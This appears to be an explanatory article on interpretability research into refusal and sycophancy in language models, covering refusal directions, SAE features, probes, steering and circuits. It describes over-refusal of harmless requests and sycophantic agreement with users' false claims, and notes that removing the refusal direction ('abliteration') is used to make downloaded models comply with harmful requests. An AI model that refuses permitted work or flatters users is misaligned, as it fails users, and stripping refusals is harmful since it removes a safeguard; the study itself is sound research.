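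The same comparison works for SAE features. Suppose the feature with a score of 0.8 also fires on 44 of 50 harmful requests that the model answered. Its score among harmful requests is then 0.9 − 0.88 = 0.02, so it tracks harm. If it instead fires on 6 of the 50, its score is 0.9 − 0.12 = 0.78, and it is a much better candidate for refusal.

Joad and colleagues made these comparisons in Gemma. The standard direction had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the direction for harmless requests (refused minus answered). Repeated estimates of the harmless-request direction had an average cosine of 0.77 with one another, so sampling noise doesn't explain the low cosine between the two directions. A researcher who wants to know why an assistant refuses a nurse's question about opioids would therefore learn little from the standard direction.

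But using all four groups doesn't isolate refusal completely. In the two-number example, the directions from the two rows are identical, whereas in Gemma their cosine was only 0.28. The groups presumably still differ in more than the model's response. For instance, the harmful requests it answers may be milder or more cleverly disguised than the ones it refuses.

Maskey and colleagues studied refusals of harmless tasks that involve alarming text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. The direction for these refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the standard refusal direction, and it varied by task. The activations for a refused translation request were closer to those for answered translation requests than to those for refusals in general. Removing the standard direction reduced refusals of harmful requests more than it reduced mistaken ones. Steering separately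 for each task eliminated the mistaken refusals and kept more of the justified ones.

A classifier can be accurate for reasons unrelated to the behavior being studied. One simple classifier could distinguish mistaken from justified refusals almost perfectly from the first layer, before the network had done much processing. The two sets of prompts came from different sources and used different words, so the classifier may have been responding to the wording.

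Researchers still use the standard contrast despite these problems. For example, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes its refusal direction from 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts.

### From a single direction to several

The method became popular because it worked well. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights and found a direction in each that controlled refusal. Removing the direction made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. People have since used the removal technique, often called abliteration, to stop downloaded models from refusing requests.

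In their replication, Maskey and colleagues reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 percent by removing one direction. The model refused none of the ordinary requests before or after the removal. These results are strong evidence that the direction matters for refusal. But Arditi and colleagues used the standard contrast, so their direction could control refusal by changing whether the model treats a request as harmful.

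It is also not the only direction that works. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used an optimization procedure to search for directions that control refusal, instead of subtracting averages. They found whole cones of them. A cone here is the set of directions

λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₙvₙ

where the v's are perpendicular to one another and none of the λ's is negative. To test a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and checked whether removing each one suppressed refusals. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. So a direction that successfully controls refusal may be one of infinitely many that would.

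Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal by reading activations at different tokens. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, the harmfulness direction comes from the user's instruction and the refusal direction from a token after it. In Zhao and colleagues' steering experiments, the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgment of the request.

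They also report that a model may judge an instruction harmless and still refuse it. So there are at least two possible explanations when an assistant won't tell a student the lethal dose of morphine. It may mistake the student for a poisoner, or it may recognize that the question is harmless and refuse anyway. The second would fit the account by Xue and colleagues, in which training ties harmless wording to refusal. The two need different fixes, since better recognition of harm would help only with the first.

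Most of the refusal direction seems to develop after a model's initial training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares the chat version of OLMo-3 with its base model, the version before chat training. In the base model, the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction.

### Eleven kinds of request

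Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. Joad and colleagues built eleven test sets from four existing collections of prompts. Six concern safety and policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern abilities the model lacks. One of these has requests for things like drawings, and the other has questions that treat the model as a person. Two more contain requests too incomplete or ambiguous to answer. The last set comes from XSTest, a benchmark for mistaken refusals, but its refused prompts are XSTest's unsafe ones, so its direction doesn't represent mistaken refusals.

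The researchers computed a direction for each set and compared every pair of directions in Gemma. Cosine similarities were typically between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were much closer, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and the XSTest set were roughly perpendicular, at −0.06. The safety and policy sets and the XSTest set formed one cluster, and the other four sets formed another.

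A cosine of 0.5 between two refusal directions could result from the design even if the two kinds of refusal have no particular resemblance. Ten of the eleven directions use the same pool of harmless prompts as the contrast set. If the average activations for hate speech, incomplete requests and answered requests were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two directions starting from the answered requests would then meet at 60 degrees, giving a cosine of 0.5, although the two kinds of refusal would be no more like each other than like an answer. Values near 1 and near 0 are therefore more informative than the typical ones.

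The directions might also have differed because the sets of prompts covered different topics. Joad and colleagues had a language model label the prompts by topic and found that every set covered many topics. They then had a model rewrite prompts to keep the topic but change the likely reason for refusal. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, steering with the resulting direction raised the number of refusals citing such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Rewriting safety prompts as unclear requests had no such effect. The directions seem to depend partly on the reason for refusing, but the evidence is mixed.

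#### Steering

To test the directions, Joad and colleagues used 200 prompts, 50 from each of the four combinations of harmful or harmless and refused or answered. These are some of the results for Gemma at the highest strength:

| Direction computed from | Cosine with general safety direction | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Most common reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
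| Help with crimes | 0.73 | 100% | 100% | Harm (88%) |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | 100% | 100% | Harm (100%) |
| Unsupported requests | 0.30 | 98% | 97% | Model's limits (100%) |
| Treating the model as a person | 0.23 | 100% | 97% | Model's limits (100%) |
| Incomplete requests | 0.13 | 92% | 94% | Unclear request (76%) |

The last column comes from a separate test on 25 harmful prompts per direction. For example, when steered with the direction for incomplete requests, the model said it didn't understand a question about stealing from an old lady.

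Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act like a single control. Whichever direction they used, more refusals of harmful requests came with more refusals of harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. Part of this similarity comes from the strength of the steering, because the directions' effects can't differ much once the model refuses nearly everything. At 60 percent of that strength, the direction for help with crimes still made Gemma refuse every harmless request, but the direction for treating the model as a person made it refuse only 66 percent. In one exception, steering Qwen-7B-Chat with the direction for incomplete requests left both refusal rates at about 50 percent, where they had started.

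Khindkar and Povarova tested the effect on wording more directly. They added the direction for harmful requests while Gemma responded to requests for its hidden instructions, which it already refused. Words about harm and illegality in its responses rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.2 for random directions. The model still refused more than 80 percent of the time. The reverse test, adding the direction for questions about the model itself while it responded to harmful requests, changed the wording much less. Each test used only ten prompts, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

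#### Ablation

Ablation gave less uniform results. Joad and colleagues removed a single safety direction and tested each model on requests that Gemma had originally refused. Gemma no longer refused any requests about hate speech, crimes or inappropriate topics, but it still refused 34 to 45 percent of the requests in the four sets that weren't about safety. The researchers report that roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests in these sets were still refused across their three models, although a few results for Llama and Qwen were lower. Refusing an impossible or unclear request must therefore depend partly on something other than the safety direction.

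Removing the direction for an individual set usually stopped few refusals. In Gemma, removing the best of the eleven directions stopped 14 percent of refusals, and removing most of them stopped less than 2 percent. Directions from a mixture of all eleven sets did better, but their effect varied with the prompts selected. Removing them stopped an average of 35 to 46 percent of refusals over five random selections, depending on the model. In Gemma, the average rose to 79 percent when the mixture included only short questions that the model had plainly refused.

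Geometry probably explains why nearly any of these directions can cause refusals while few can prevent them. Suppose refusal depends on a direction u, and another direction r has a cosine of 0.5 with it. Steering with r at double strength moves an activation as far along u as steering with u itself. Removing r is much less effective, because an activation that points along u keeps 1 − 0.5² = 75 percent of its component in that direction. So if removing a direction prevents refusals, that is stronger evidence that the model normally uses it than if steering with it causes refusals.

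The result also depends on how researchers count refusals. Khindkar and Povarova removed 250 SAE features associated with Gemma's responses to questions about itself. Refusals of such questions fell from 100 to 35 percent when counted by a program that searched for typical refusal phrases. But when a language model judged the replies, most of the change was from formal refusals to polite deflections, and Gemma revealed little more than before.

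#### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used SAE features to investigate why such different directions have similar effects. For each of the eleven sets, they listed the 1,000 features with the highest firing-rate scores. At layer 20 of Gemma, 893 features were on all eleven lists. They interpret these as a core that all kinds of refusal share, alongside a smaller number of specialized features, such as one for requests to draw scenes and portraits and another for exact predictions of the future.

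Many features in this core may have little to do with refusal, so its size is less impressive than it looks. Khindkar and Povarova report that a dictionary of this size for the same model and layer has about 91 features active at a time. If the same is true here, the firing rates of all the features on refused prompts add up to about 91, so the average score on a list of 1,000 can't be more than about 0.09. That is close to the 0.08 of the feature that fired on almost everything. The common pool of harmless prompts could also have put the same features on most of the lists.

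The highest-ranked features provide better evidence. For each set, Joad and colleagues rebuilt the refusal direction from these features alone, and the rebuilt direction had an average cosine of 0.85 to 0.97 with the original. Some of these features recurred across sets, including ones that a language model described as responding to harmful or prohibited requests. This supports the idea that refusals share a common component, but it isn't enough to estimate the component's size precisely.

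### SAE features compared with probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds the results and predicts "refusal" if the total is high enough. The weights form a direction, which may not match the difference in means. A probe can give little weight to something that varies widely within both groups, such as the topic, while a difference in means includes it whenever the two groups' averages differ. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, Kazei found that the two directions were 63 degrees apart.

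It is not clear that SAE features predict behavior better than raw activations. *A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, 2026) trained probes of both kinds to recognize sycophancy in Gemma models and reports two conflicting sets of results. In one set, the probe on raw activations is 100 percent accurate and the probe on SAE features is 93 to 100 percent accurate. In the other, the figures are about 60 percent for raw activations and 80 percent for SAE features. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

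Even the perfect score may not show that the probe detects sycophancy. In the paper's example, the sycophantic case starts with a prompt about an expert panel's mistaken consensus, while the other case starts with a plain question. A probe could separate the two by detecting the pressure in the prompt, whether or not the model gave in to it.

Kazei guards against this by comparing each probe with classifiers that see only the text of the question, because a probe that can't beat them provides no evidence of anything beyond what is already in that text. The probes and classifiers predicted whether a model would admit ignorance or invent an answer on 784 factual questions. Qwen3-1.7B refused only questions about events after its training data ended, so a classifier could do fairly well by looking for recent dates. The probe was still 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best text classifier.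 The advantage was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 points for Llama 3.2 3B, which was within the normal variation between tests.

The main advantage of an SAE is that it divides a direction into parts that researchers can describe and test separately. Kazei did this for refusals in Qwen3-1.7B, which nearly always began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". SAE feature 2191, which promotes the word "As", fired on all of the refusals and 49 percent of the wrong answers, for a score of 0.51. Kazei then added the feature's vector to the activations on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. In every case, the most likely first word became a refusal opening.

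But only about a third of the resulting replies were refusals. In the rest, the model gave an answer after the opening. Kazei got about the same result by forcing the model to start with the opening words, without changing its activations. So this feature controls how a reply begins, and the later text determines whether it becomes a refusal. A researcher who measured only the first word would have greatly overestimated the feature's role.

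The other features in the group show that a firing rate can mislead. One associated with apologies fired on 97 percent of refusals, but the model's refusals contained no apologies, and strengthening the feature didn't produce any. A third feature, for hedging about time, best distinguished refusals from wrong answers. Kazei tested the causal effect of the "As" feature but not of this one, so its causal role is unknown. A plain probe would have combined all of these features into one direction.

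SAEs also have drawbacks. They have to be trained for the model being studied, and Joad and colleagues couldn't find one for Qwen-7B-Chat. They also lose information. Kazei's SAE captured only about half of the variation in the activations, so the model may still have a signal for invented answers even though the SAE had no feature for it.

Descriptions of features can depend on the examples used to write them. In the study by Joad and colleagues, a language model labeled feature 550 "Commissioned public-harm communications" when it saw examples from all the datasets. When it saw only examples of unsupported requests, it labeled the same feature "Unsupported modality request", meaning a request for something like an image or a recording. A reviewer who saw only one label could easily misunderstand what the feature responds to.

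Some relevant features may not fire at all during ordinary refusals. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched for sets of features whose removal made a model comply with harmful requests. Many of the features they found had descriptions involving punctuation or programming, with no obvious connection to refusal. Others became active only after the researchers removed different features, apparently as backups. Leaving these backup features in place often allowed the model to keep refusing. Their firing-rate score could be zero, so a low score isn't enough to rule a feature out.

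## Checking whether one name covers one cause, with sycophancy as the case

An internal direction explains a class of behavior only if the episodes in the class have one main cause and the direction helps produce the behavior in ordinary use, as well as controlling it in experiments. Finding a direction that correlates with the behavior doesn't establish either condition. The episodes under one name may have several causes, and a direction that researchers can use to switch the behavior on may play little part when the model shows it without intervention.

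Sycophancy is a good case for both tests because the name can cover behaviors as different as accepting a wrong sum, praising a dull question and abandoning one's side of a debate. People also react differently to different kinds of sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) develops a rating scale with three facets. High ratings for excitement were associated with favorable impressions of the model, but high ratings for obsequiousness were not.

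### Separating agreement from praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* sorts replies by whether the model agrees with the user's claim and whether its answer is correct:

| | Answer is correct | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Model disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

The questions covered arithmetic and simple facts, and the main experiments used only those to which the model knew the answer. If a user wrongly says that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model also answers 5, the reply belongs in the top right cell. Praise is labeled separately. The researchers added lines such as "That was such an insightful question" to some replies, whether or not the user's claim was true.

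The researchers computed a direction for each behavior, using a difference in means, at each layer of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open model. In layers 2 to 10, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. At that depth, the activations distinguish agreement from disagreement but hardly distinguish the two kinds of agreement. The similarity falls to about 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovers from layer 30. The praise direction has a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer.

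This pattern could arise without any mechanism specific to sycophancy. Imagine activations with two numbers. The first is 1 if the model agrees and −1 if it disagrees, and the second is 1 if the user's claim is true and −1 if it is false:

| Kind of reply | Activation |
|---|---|
| Genuine agreement | (1, 1) |
| Sycophantic agreement | (1, −1) |
| Correct disagreement | (−1, −1) |
| Incorrect disagreement | (−1, 1) |

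Suppose all four kinds are equally common. Subtracting the average of the other three from each kind of agreement gives (4/3, 4/3) for genuine agreement and (4/3, −4/3) for sycophantic agreement, which have a cosine of 0. In an early layer that doesn't yet represent whether the claim is true, the second number would be 0 for all four kinds, so both directions would be (4/3, 0) and their cosine would be 1. A general agreement signal and a general truth signal would therefore be enough to produce the fall in cosine from 0.99 to 0.07.

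Steering is a stronger test because it shows whether one behavior can change without the others. In Qwen3-30B, steering with the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behavior's rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the largest change in another behavior averaged 1.0 point. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering with the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points, and the largest change in another behavior was 7.9 points. The effect was clearly selective in only 11 to 63 percent of layers, depending on the model and the behavior.

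The results for agreement are less conclusive than they look, because before steering the model already agreed with every correct claim and almost no incorrect ones. Steering toward agreement of any kind could therefore raise only sycophantic agreement, and steering away from agreement could lower only genuine agreement. The evidence that praise is separate from agreement is stronger, because praise had room to rise when the researchers steered toward sycophantic agreement, and it barely moved.

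The checks on more natural conversations are more informative about agreement. One used 2,451 prompts about common misconceptions, such as one from a user who suspects there is a secret military base under Denver Airport. Without steering, 49.8 percent of the replies agreed with misinformation and 6.2 percent correctly agreed with a true claim. Steering with the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behavior 4.5 times as much as any other behavior. For genuine agreement, the ratio was 2.9. The researchers didn't filter these questions for what the model knew, so it may have agreed with some false claims because it didn't know they were false.

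The other check used SYCON-Bench, in which a user presses a false assumption over several turns. Steering toward sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for steering toward genuine agreement. But sycophantic and genuine agreement steering increased the number of times the model changed its position by about as much, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively. Neither benchmark tests praise directly.

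### Why a single direction can still work

Nina Rimsky and colleagues in 2024, and Runjin Chen and colleagues in 2025, each changed sycophancy with a single direction, but sycophancy could still have separate parts. Suppose agreement corresponds to the direction (1, 0) and praise to (0, 1). Examples that mix the two would give a direction of about (0.71, 0.71). Adding it would move an activation 71 percent as far toward agreement as adding (1, 0) would, and equally far toward praise. Both behaviors would increase, so the experiment's success doesn't establish whether they have one cause or two.

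Grouping kinds of sycophancy together is more of a problem when they are less alike. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares giving in on a false factual claim with giving in on a matter of opinion. It borrows the standard of double dissociation from cognitive science, under which two processes are distinct if each can be impaired while the other stays intact.

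Whether factual and opinion sycophancy appeared to share a cause depended on the model. In Gemma-3-12B, their directions had a cosine of 0.84, and steering with either one changed both kinds by similar amounts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two were only partly separate. The cosine was −0.11, and a probe trained on factual cases scored 0.91 on new factual cases but 0.61 on opinion cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But each direction still affected the other kind. Steering with the factual direction changed factual sycophancy by 22 points and opinion sycophancy by 19, while steering with the opinion direction changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points and factual sycophancy by 11.

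Baez and colleagues then tried to reduce both kinds in Llama without degrading the replies. One combined direction lowered factual sycophancy to 11 percent and opinion sycophancy to 14 percent at best. Applying the two directions separately lowered them to 9 and 7 percent.

Behaviors can also share parts of the network without sharing a direction. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. In twelve open models, many of the heads that responded most to a user's false belief also responded most to false statements in general, with a median overlap of 67 percent. Agreement on matters of opinion also used many of these heads, but its direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors. Someone who compared only heads might therefore treat factual and opinion sycophancy as one class,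 even though their directions would separate them.

When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy rose from 28 to 81 percent, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69 to 70 percent. These heads apparently help keep the model from agreeing with a user's mistakes. The result also fits the idea that sycophantic agreement involves a general signal about whether a claim is true.

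A classifier that separates two groups of activations is much weaker evidence that the groups have different causes. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) instructed a Gemma-2 model to play characters who agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A judge that read only the replies identified the character about 58 percent of the time, while a probe on the activations was always right from layer 14 onward. But the probe could have been detecting the instructions, which differed between characters. The researchers also tried situations without assigned characters, and a probe still reached 96.7 percent. Each situation was designed to induce one of the three motives, though, so that probe could have been detecting differences between the situations. All three motives also shared a dominant direction, so the probe's accuracy doesn't establish three separate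 causes.

### What a rate of changed answers hides

Researchers can vary the pressure on a model to look for separate causes without access to its internals. A common measure of sycophancy is the flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes when the user pushes back. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, broke this rate down for eleven commercial models. They replayed a question and the model's answer, added one line from the user, and asked for the answer again. As a control, they repeated this without the added line, which let them subtract the changes that would have happened anyway.

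Some of the lines asserted the opposite answer, and others challenged the model's answer without offering another. On 240 moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control after a fairly confident opposing opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict 13 points more often after the opinion and 22 points more often after the challenge. The models ranked similarly across different opinions (average correlation 0.82) and across different challenges (0.88), but the correlation between their rankings for an opinion and for a challenge was −0.01. A model's resistance to one kind of pressure was therefore almost useless for predicting its resistance to the other.

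The answer format can hide this difference. When the models had to answer yes or no, the correlation between the two kinds of pressure rose to between 0.34 and 0.65, depending on how the researchers counted. Part of the increase came from the models' tendency to say "no" under pressure however the question was phrased. A developer who used only yes-or-no questions could mistake this tendency for evidence of a single cause.

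A changed answer may also be an improvement. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones after an opposing opinion. It wrote out calculations in 15 percent of its control replies, but in 70 to 91 percent under most polite forms of pressure. Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones, usually without showing a calculation. Sonnet was mostly rechecking its work and Haiku was mostly giving in, but measuring sycophancy by flip rate treats both the same way.

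*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses four rates (sycophancy, regression, correction and self-correction) to distinguish cases by whether the original answer, the user's opinion and the new answer were right. It also measures how often right and wrong answers stay unchanged.

Uncertainty is another possible cause. Huang and Zhang asked each moral question 21 times without pressure. The effect of an opposing opinion was about 40 points larger on questions where a model's answers had been divided than on those where all 21 agreed. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern when a user suggested a wrong answer. GPT-3.5 switched to that answer in 32 percent of cases where its original answer was correct and 61 percent where it was wrong. When the model had to reason step by step, these rates fell to 24 and 27 percent.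 For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning raised the rate for originally correct answers from 8 to 17 percent, so it isn't a reliable remedy.

### When the class is too narrow

A cause can also produce behavior outside the class being explained. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that agreeing with a user's false belief is one case of a broader process, in which a model revises its answer after receiving new information. The process is often useful, but it fails when the model gives an unsupported claim too much weight.

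Researchers added a false claim to questions that a model had answered correctly, and varied the claim's source. The models followed experts, reference works and other apparently reliable sources more often than they followed the user. They also followed the user more often than a neutral third party, so the user's role still mattered somewhat. But it made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, which is hard to explain if the model agrees mainly to please the user.

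An earlier experiment seems to conflict with this. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that seven open models agreed with self-described beginners and experts at almost the same rate, with a gap of at most 4.4 points between the two groups. But its models were smaller, and its users described their own expertise, whereas Shapira and colleagues attributed the claim to a separate source. A model could give weight to a textbook and still ignore a user's stated credentials.

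The broader class also changes what counts as a good fix, because a model that defers less to users can also defer less to reliable sources. Claude Opus 5 followed the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. But it followed a more credible source only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5, and on half of the test questions, following the suggestion would have corrected a mistake. Instructions that warned the models only about deferring to users also made them follow other sources less. In open models, Shapira and colleagues zeroed a small group of weights that supported sycophancy, and the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have counted all of these results as improvements.

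Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, looked for a shared cause in what they call addressivity, the quality of being directed at someone. A chat reply has it, while a continuation of a news article usually doesn't. To find SAE features for addressivity, they compared activations on inputs with the same content but different cues, such as an instruction to respond to the user versus one to continue the text. They then steered two chat models and their base versions.

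Strengthening one of these features in the chat version of Gemma-2-9B made the model drop correct answers more often when challenged, from 75 to 85 percent of the time. It also raised the model's score for validating people who describe a personal conflict from 0.50 to 0.81. Across all the benchmarks, 58 of 60 comparisons in this model showed a statistically significant change in the expected direction, as did 54 of 60 in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, but only 4 of 64 in the base models. Random features had no such effect.

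Who the model is addressing seems to matter little. Sun and colleagues trained two Gemma models on conversations in which the label "John" replaced "user". The models were about as sycophantic toward five other names as toward John. This is compatible with the result for the private grader, because that request also reached the model as a message to answer.

The steering results suggest that different kinds of sycophancy can share an earlier influence, even if their directions diverge later. But because these results come from artificially strengthening a feature, they don't show how much that feature contributes when a model flatters someone in an ordinary conversation.

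### Controlling a behavior and producing it

Being able to steer a behavior reveals little about how a model normally produces it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports steering vectors much larger than the natural changes in the models' activations. The researchers then kept a word task the same but changed which labels stood for its answers. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering didn't reverse to match them. Steering had changed the output without putting the model into the state in which it would normally do the task.

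Jain and colleagues found a similar gap in sycophancy, where a few directions were enough to induce the behavior but the model didn't depend on them. Adding the directions to a neutral run reproduced 98 percent of the behavioral shift for agreement that seeks approval and 86 percent for agreement out of warmth. Removing them from an already sycophantic run changed the output by less than 7 percent.

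Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, design a more detailed test and apply it to refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They start with a direction at one layer and call an activation's position along it the coordinate. They then look for two circuits, which are sets of connections between parts of the network that together account for some effect. The reconstruction circuit lies before this layer and builds up the coordinate, while the transmission circuit lies after it and carries the effect of steering to the model's words.

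To find a circuit, they compare a clean run with a corrupted one. For the refusal reconstruction circuit, the clean run is the model's normal response to a harmful request, and the corrupted run has the refusal direction removed. An algorithm estimates how much each connection contributes to the difference. The researchers then run the model with clean values on the selected connections and corrupted values everywhere else, and also the other way round. Two scores follow:

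F = (circuit only − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

N = (clean − circuit ablated) / (clean − corrupted)

F, the faithfulness score, measures how much of the effect the circuit recovers by itself. N measures how much of the effect disappears without the circuit. Suppose the clean run scores 5 and the corrupted run −5. If the circuit alone scores 4, then F = 9/10 = 90 percent. If the model scores −4 without the circuit, N is also 90 percent. The researchers call a circuit faithful if F is at least 85 percent.

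#### Refusal

A small reconstruction circuit was enough for refusal. It contained 699 of 260,956 possible connections and had an F of 98.8 percent and an N of 93.9 percent on 64 held-out harmful requests.

The researchers then tested whether this one coordinate could undo the damage from ablating a circuit. For this they used the 3,000 connections with the highest scores, which need not form complete paths through the network. They measured the log-odds of a refusal at the end of the prompt, a number that is higher when a refusal is more likely:

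| Condition | Log-odds of refusal |
|---|---|
| Normal model | 4.943 |
| Circuit ablated | −9.734 |
| Circuit ablated, coordinate restored | 4.099 |

Ablation lowered the score by 14.677, and restoring the coordinate at layer 15 recovered 13.833 of that, or 94.2 percent. Ablating random circuits left the score between 4.55 and 4.70, so the drop didn't come merely from removing that many connections.

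This is strong evidence that the circuit acts on refusal mainly through that coordinate. But the researchers chose the connections for their contribution to the coordinate, so damaging them should mostly affect it. We therefore can't treat 94.2 percent as the share of ordinary refusals that the direction explains. The direction also came from contrasting harmful and harmless prompts, which can mix harmfulness with refusal.

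Steering away from refusal lowered refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 3 percent. It worked through a separate circuit of 8,000 connections. Refusals still fell to 9 percent when the effect could travel only through this circuit, and returned to 98 percent when the researchers blocked the circuit.

Dividing the network at the direction also gave a more compact description. Together, the circuits before and after layer 15 reached 85.6 percent faithfulness with 10,699 connections, while a circuit traced directly from input to output needed 21,605 connections for similar faithfulness.

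#### Sycophancy

The researchers gave the model each question with an instruction either to be sycophantic or not to be. They computed one direction from activations on the prompts and another from activations on the replies. On 300 held-out questions, steering with the prompt direction closed 54.5 percent of the gap in sycophancy between the two instructions. The reply direction closed 21.0 percent, and both together closed 74.9 percent. Both directions can therefore control the behavior.

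The transmission circuit for the reply direction was small, with only 2,998 connections. Steering against sycophancy lowered the average score from 80.2 to 38.7. Steering only through this circuit lowered it to 39.4, and steering with the circuit blocked left it at 80.0. From these results alone, a researcher could easily conclude that this was the model's sycophancy circuit.

The part that builds the direction was much broader. For the prompt direction, the first complete circuit to pass the 85 percent threshold had 16,451 connections, more than twenty times as many as the refusal reconstruction circuit. For the reply direction, even the largest circuit tested, with 14,656 connections, reached only 77.1 percent.

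To measure how much of the sycophancy passed through the reply direction, the researchers compared the model's preference for stored sycophantic and normal answers under the two instructions. They then took the run with the sycophantic instruction and replaced parts of its activations at layer 20 with values from the other run:

| What the researchers replaced | Share of the shift in preference removed |
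|---|---|
| The coordinate along the reply direction | 29.7% |
| Everything except that coordinate | 48.5% |
| The complete activation | 80.8% |

The direction accounts for less than a third of the change, and replacing everything else has a larger effect. These percentages come from separate interventions, so they need not add up to 100%. The direction is only part of the normal cause, because the instruction also changes much else, but steering can still work well by pushing that one coordinate hard enough to change the reply.

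Comparing whole runs also shows that sycophancy depends on many connections. With only the 9,776 most important connections active, the sycophancy score fell from its usual 82 to 27. Removing just those connections lowered it to 20, so the model needed them, but they weren't enough by themselves. With a circuit of nearly 100,000 connections active, the score was 75.

The 94.2 percent figure for refusal measures recovery after the researchers damaged a circuit, while the 29.7 percent figure for sycophancy measures part of the change between two instructions, so the two aren't directly comparable. A test that measured both behaviors the same way might show a smaller difference, but the sizes of the reconstruction circuits also suggest that sycophancy is less compact than refusal.

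All these results come from one model with 7 billion weights. The model was instructed to be sycophantic, and different parts of the network may be responsible when it gives in to a user without that instruction. A single language model judged how sycophantic the replies were. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu note that a different corrupted run can lead to a different circuit, so the circuits they found may not be the only ones.

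### When to split a class

A class should be split if changing a suspected cause changes one part and leaves another nearly unchanged, provided the second part had room to change. The result should hold on new examples and in the model being explained. By this standard, praise and sycophantic agreement are separate in the models tested. Factual and opinion sycophancy are at least partly separate in Llama-3.1-8B, but there is little reason to split them in Gemma-3-12B. A low cosine similarity or an accurate probe is a reason to run this test, but neither is enough to justify a split.

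The behaviors can be kept in one class if the same change affects all parts of the class by similar amounts and an explanation based on one part predicts the behavior in the others. If the change also affects behavior outside the class, the explanation should cover that behavior too. For example, an explanation of why a model follows users' false claims should also be tested on corrections from reliable sources.

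Tests of behavior and tests of internals may disagree about whether to split sycophancy into separate categories. Even if opinions and challenges turn out to share a mechanism, acting through the same internal direction, a developer would still need to report their flip rates separately, because a model can resist one and give in to the other.

The second test determines how strong a claim the explanation can make:

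| One cause for the class? | Does the feature help produce the behavior? | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An explanation of the class, with the share of the natural behavior that the feature accounts for |
| Yes | Only partly, or unknown | A way to control the behavior, with its main cause still open |
| No | Yes, for one part | An explanation of that part, and separate rates for the others |
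| No | Only partly, or unknown | Separate rates, and any steering results for each part |

The reply direction for sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B belongs in the last row, since nobody has shown that the sycophancy in that experiment has a single cause. A developer could report that steering with the direction roughly halves the sycophancy score and that the direction accounts for about 30 percent of the change caused by the instruction, but these findings fall well short of showing that it is "the cause of sycophancy".

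## Computing which training examples influence a class of behavior

A sycophancy direction comes from training, but the activations don't show which training examples produced it. Influence functions can estimate this, but the usual version measures influence on a single reply. Applying it to a class of behavior, such as sycophancy or refusal, requires changing what it measures.

### Deriving the formula

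Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average loss over the training data. The loss on an example is low when the model gives that example's text a high probability. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight. At the best possible weights, the gradient of the average loss is zero, because otherwise a small change to the weights would reduce the loss further.

Now suppose one example, z, counts for slightly more, by an extra weight ε. The best weights shift by some amount Δ, until the total gradient is zero again:

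H Δ + ε ∇L(z) = 0

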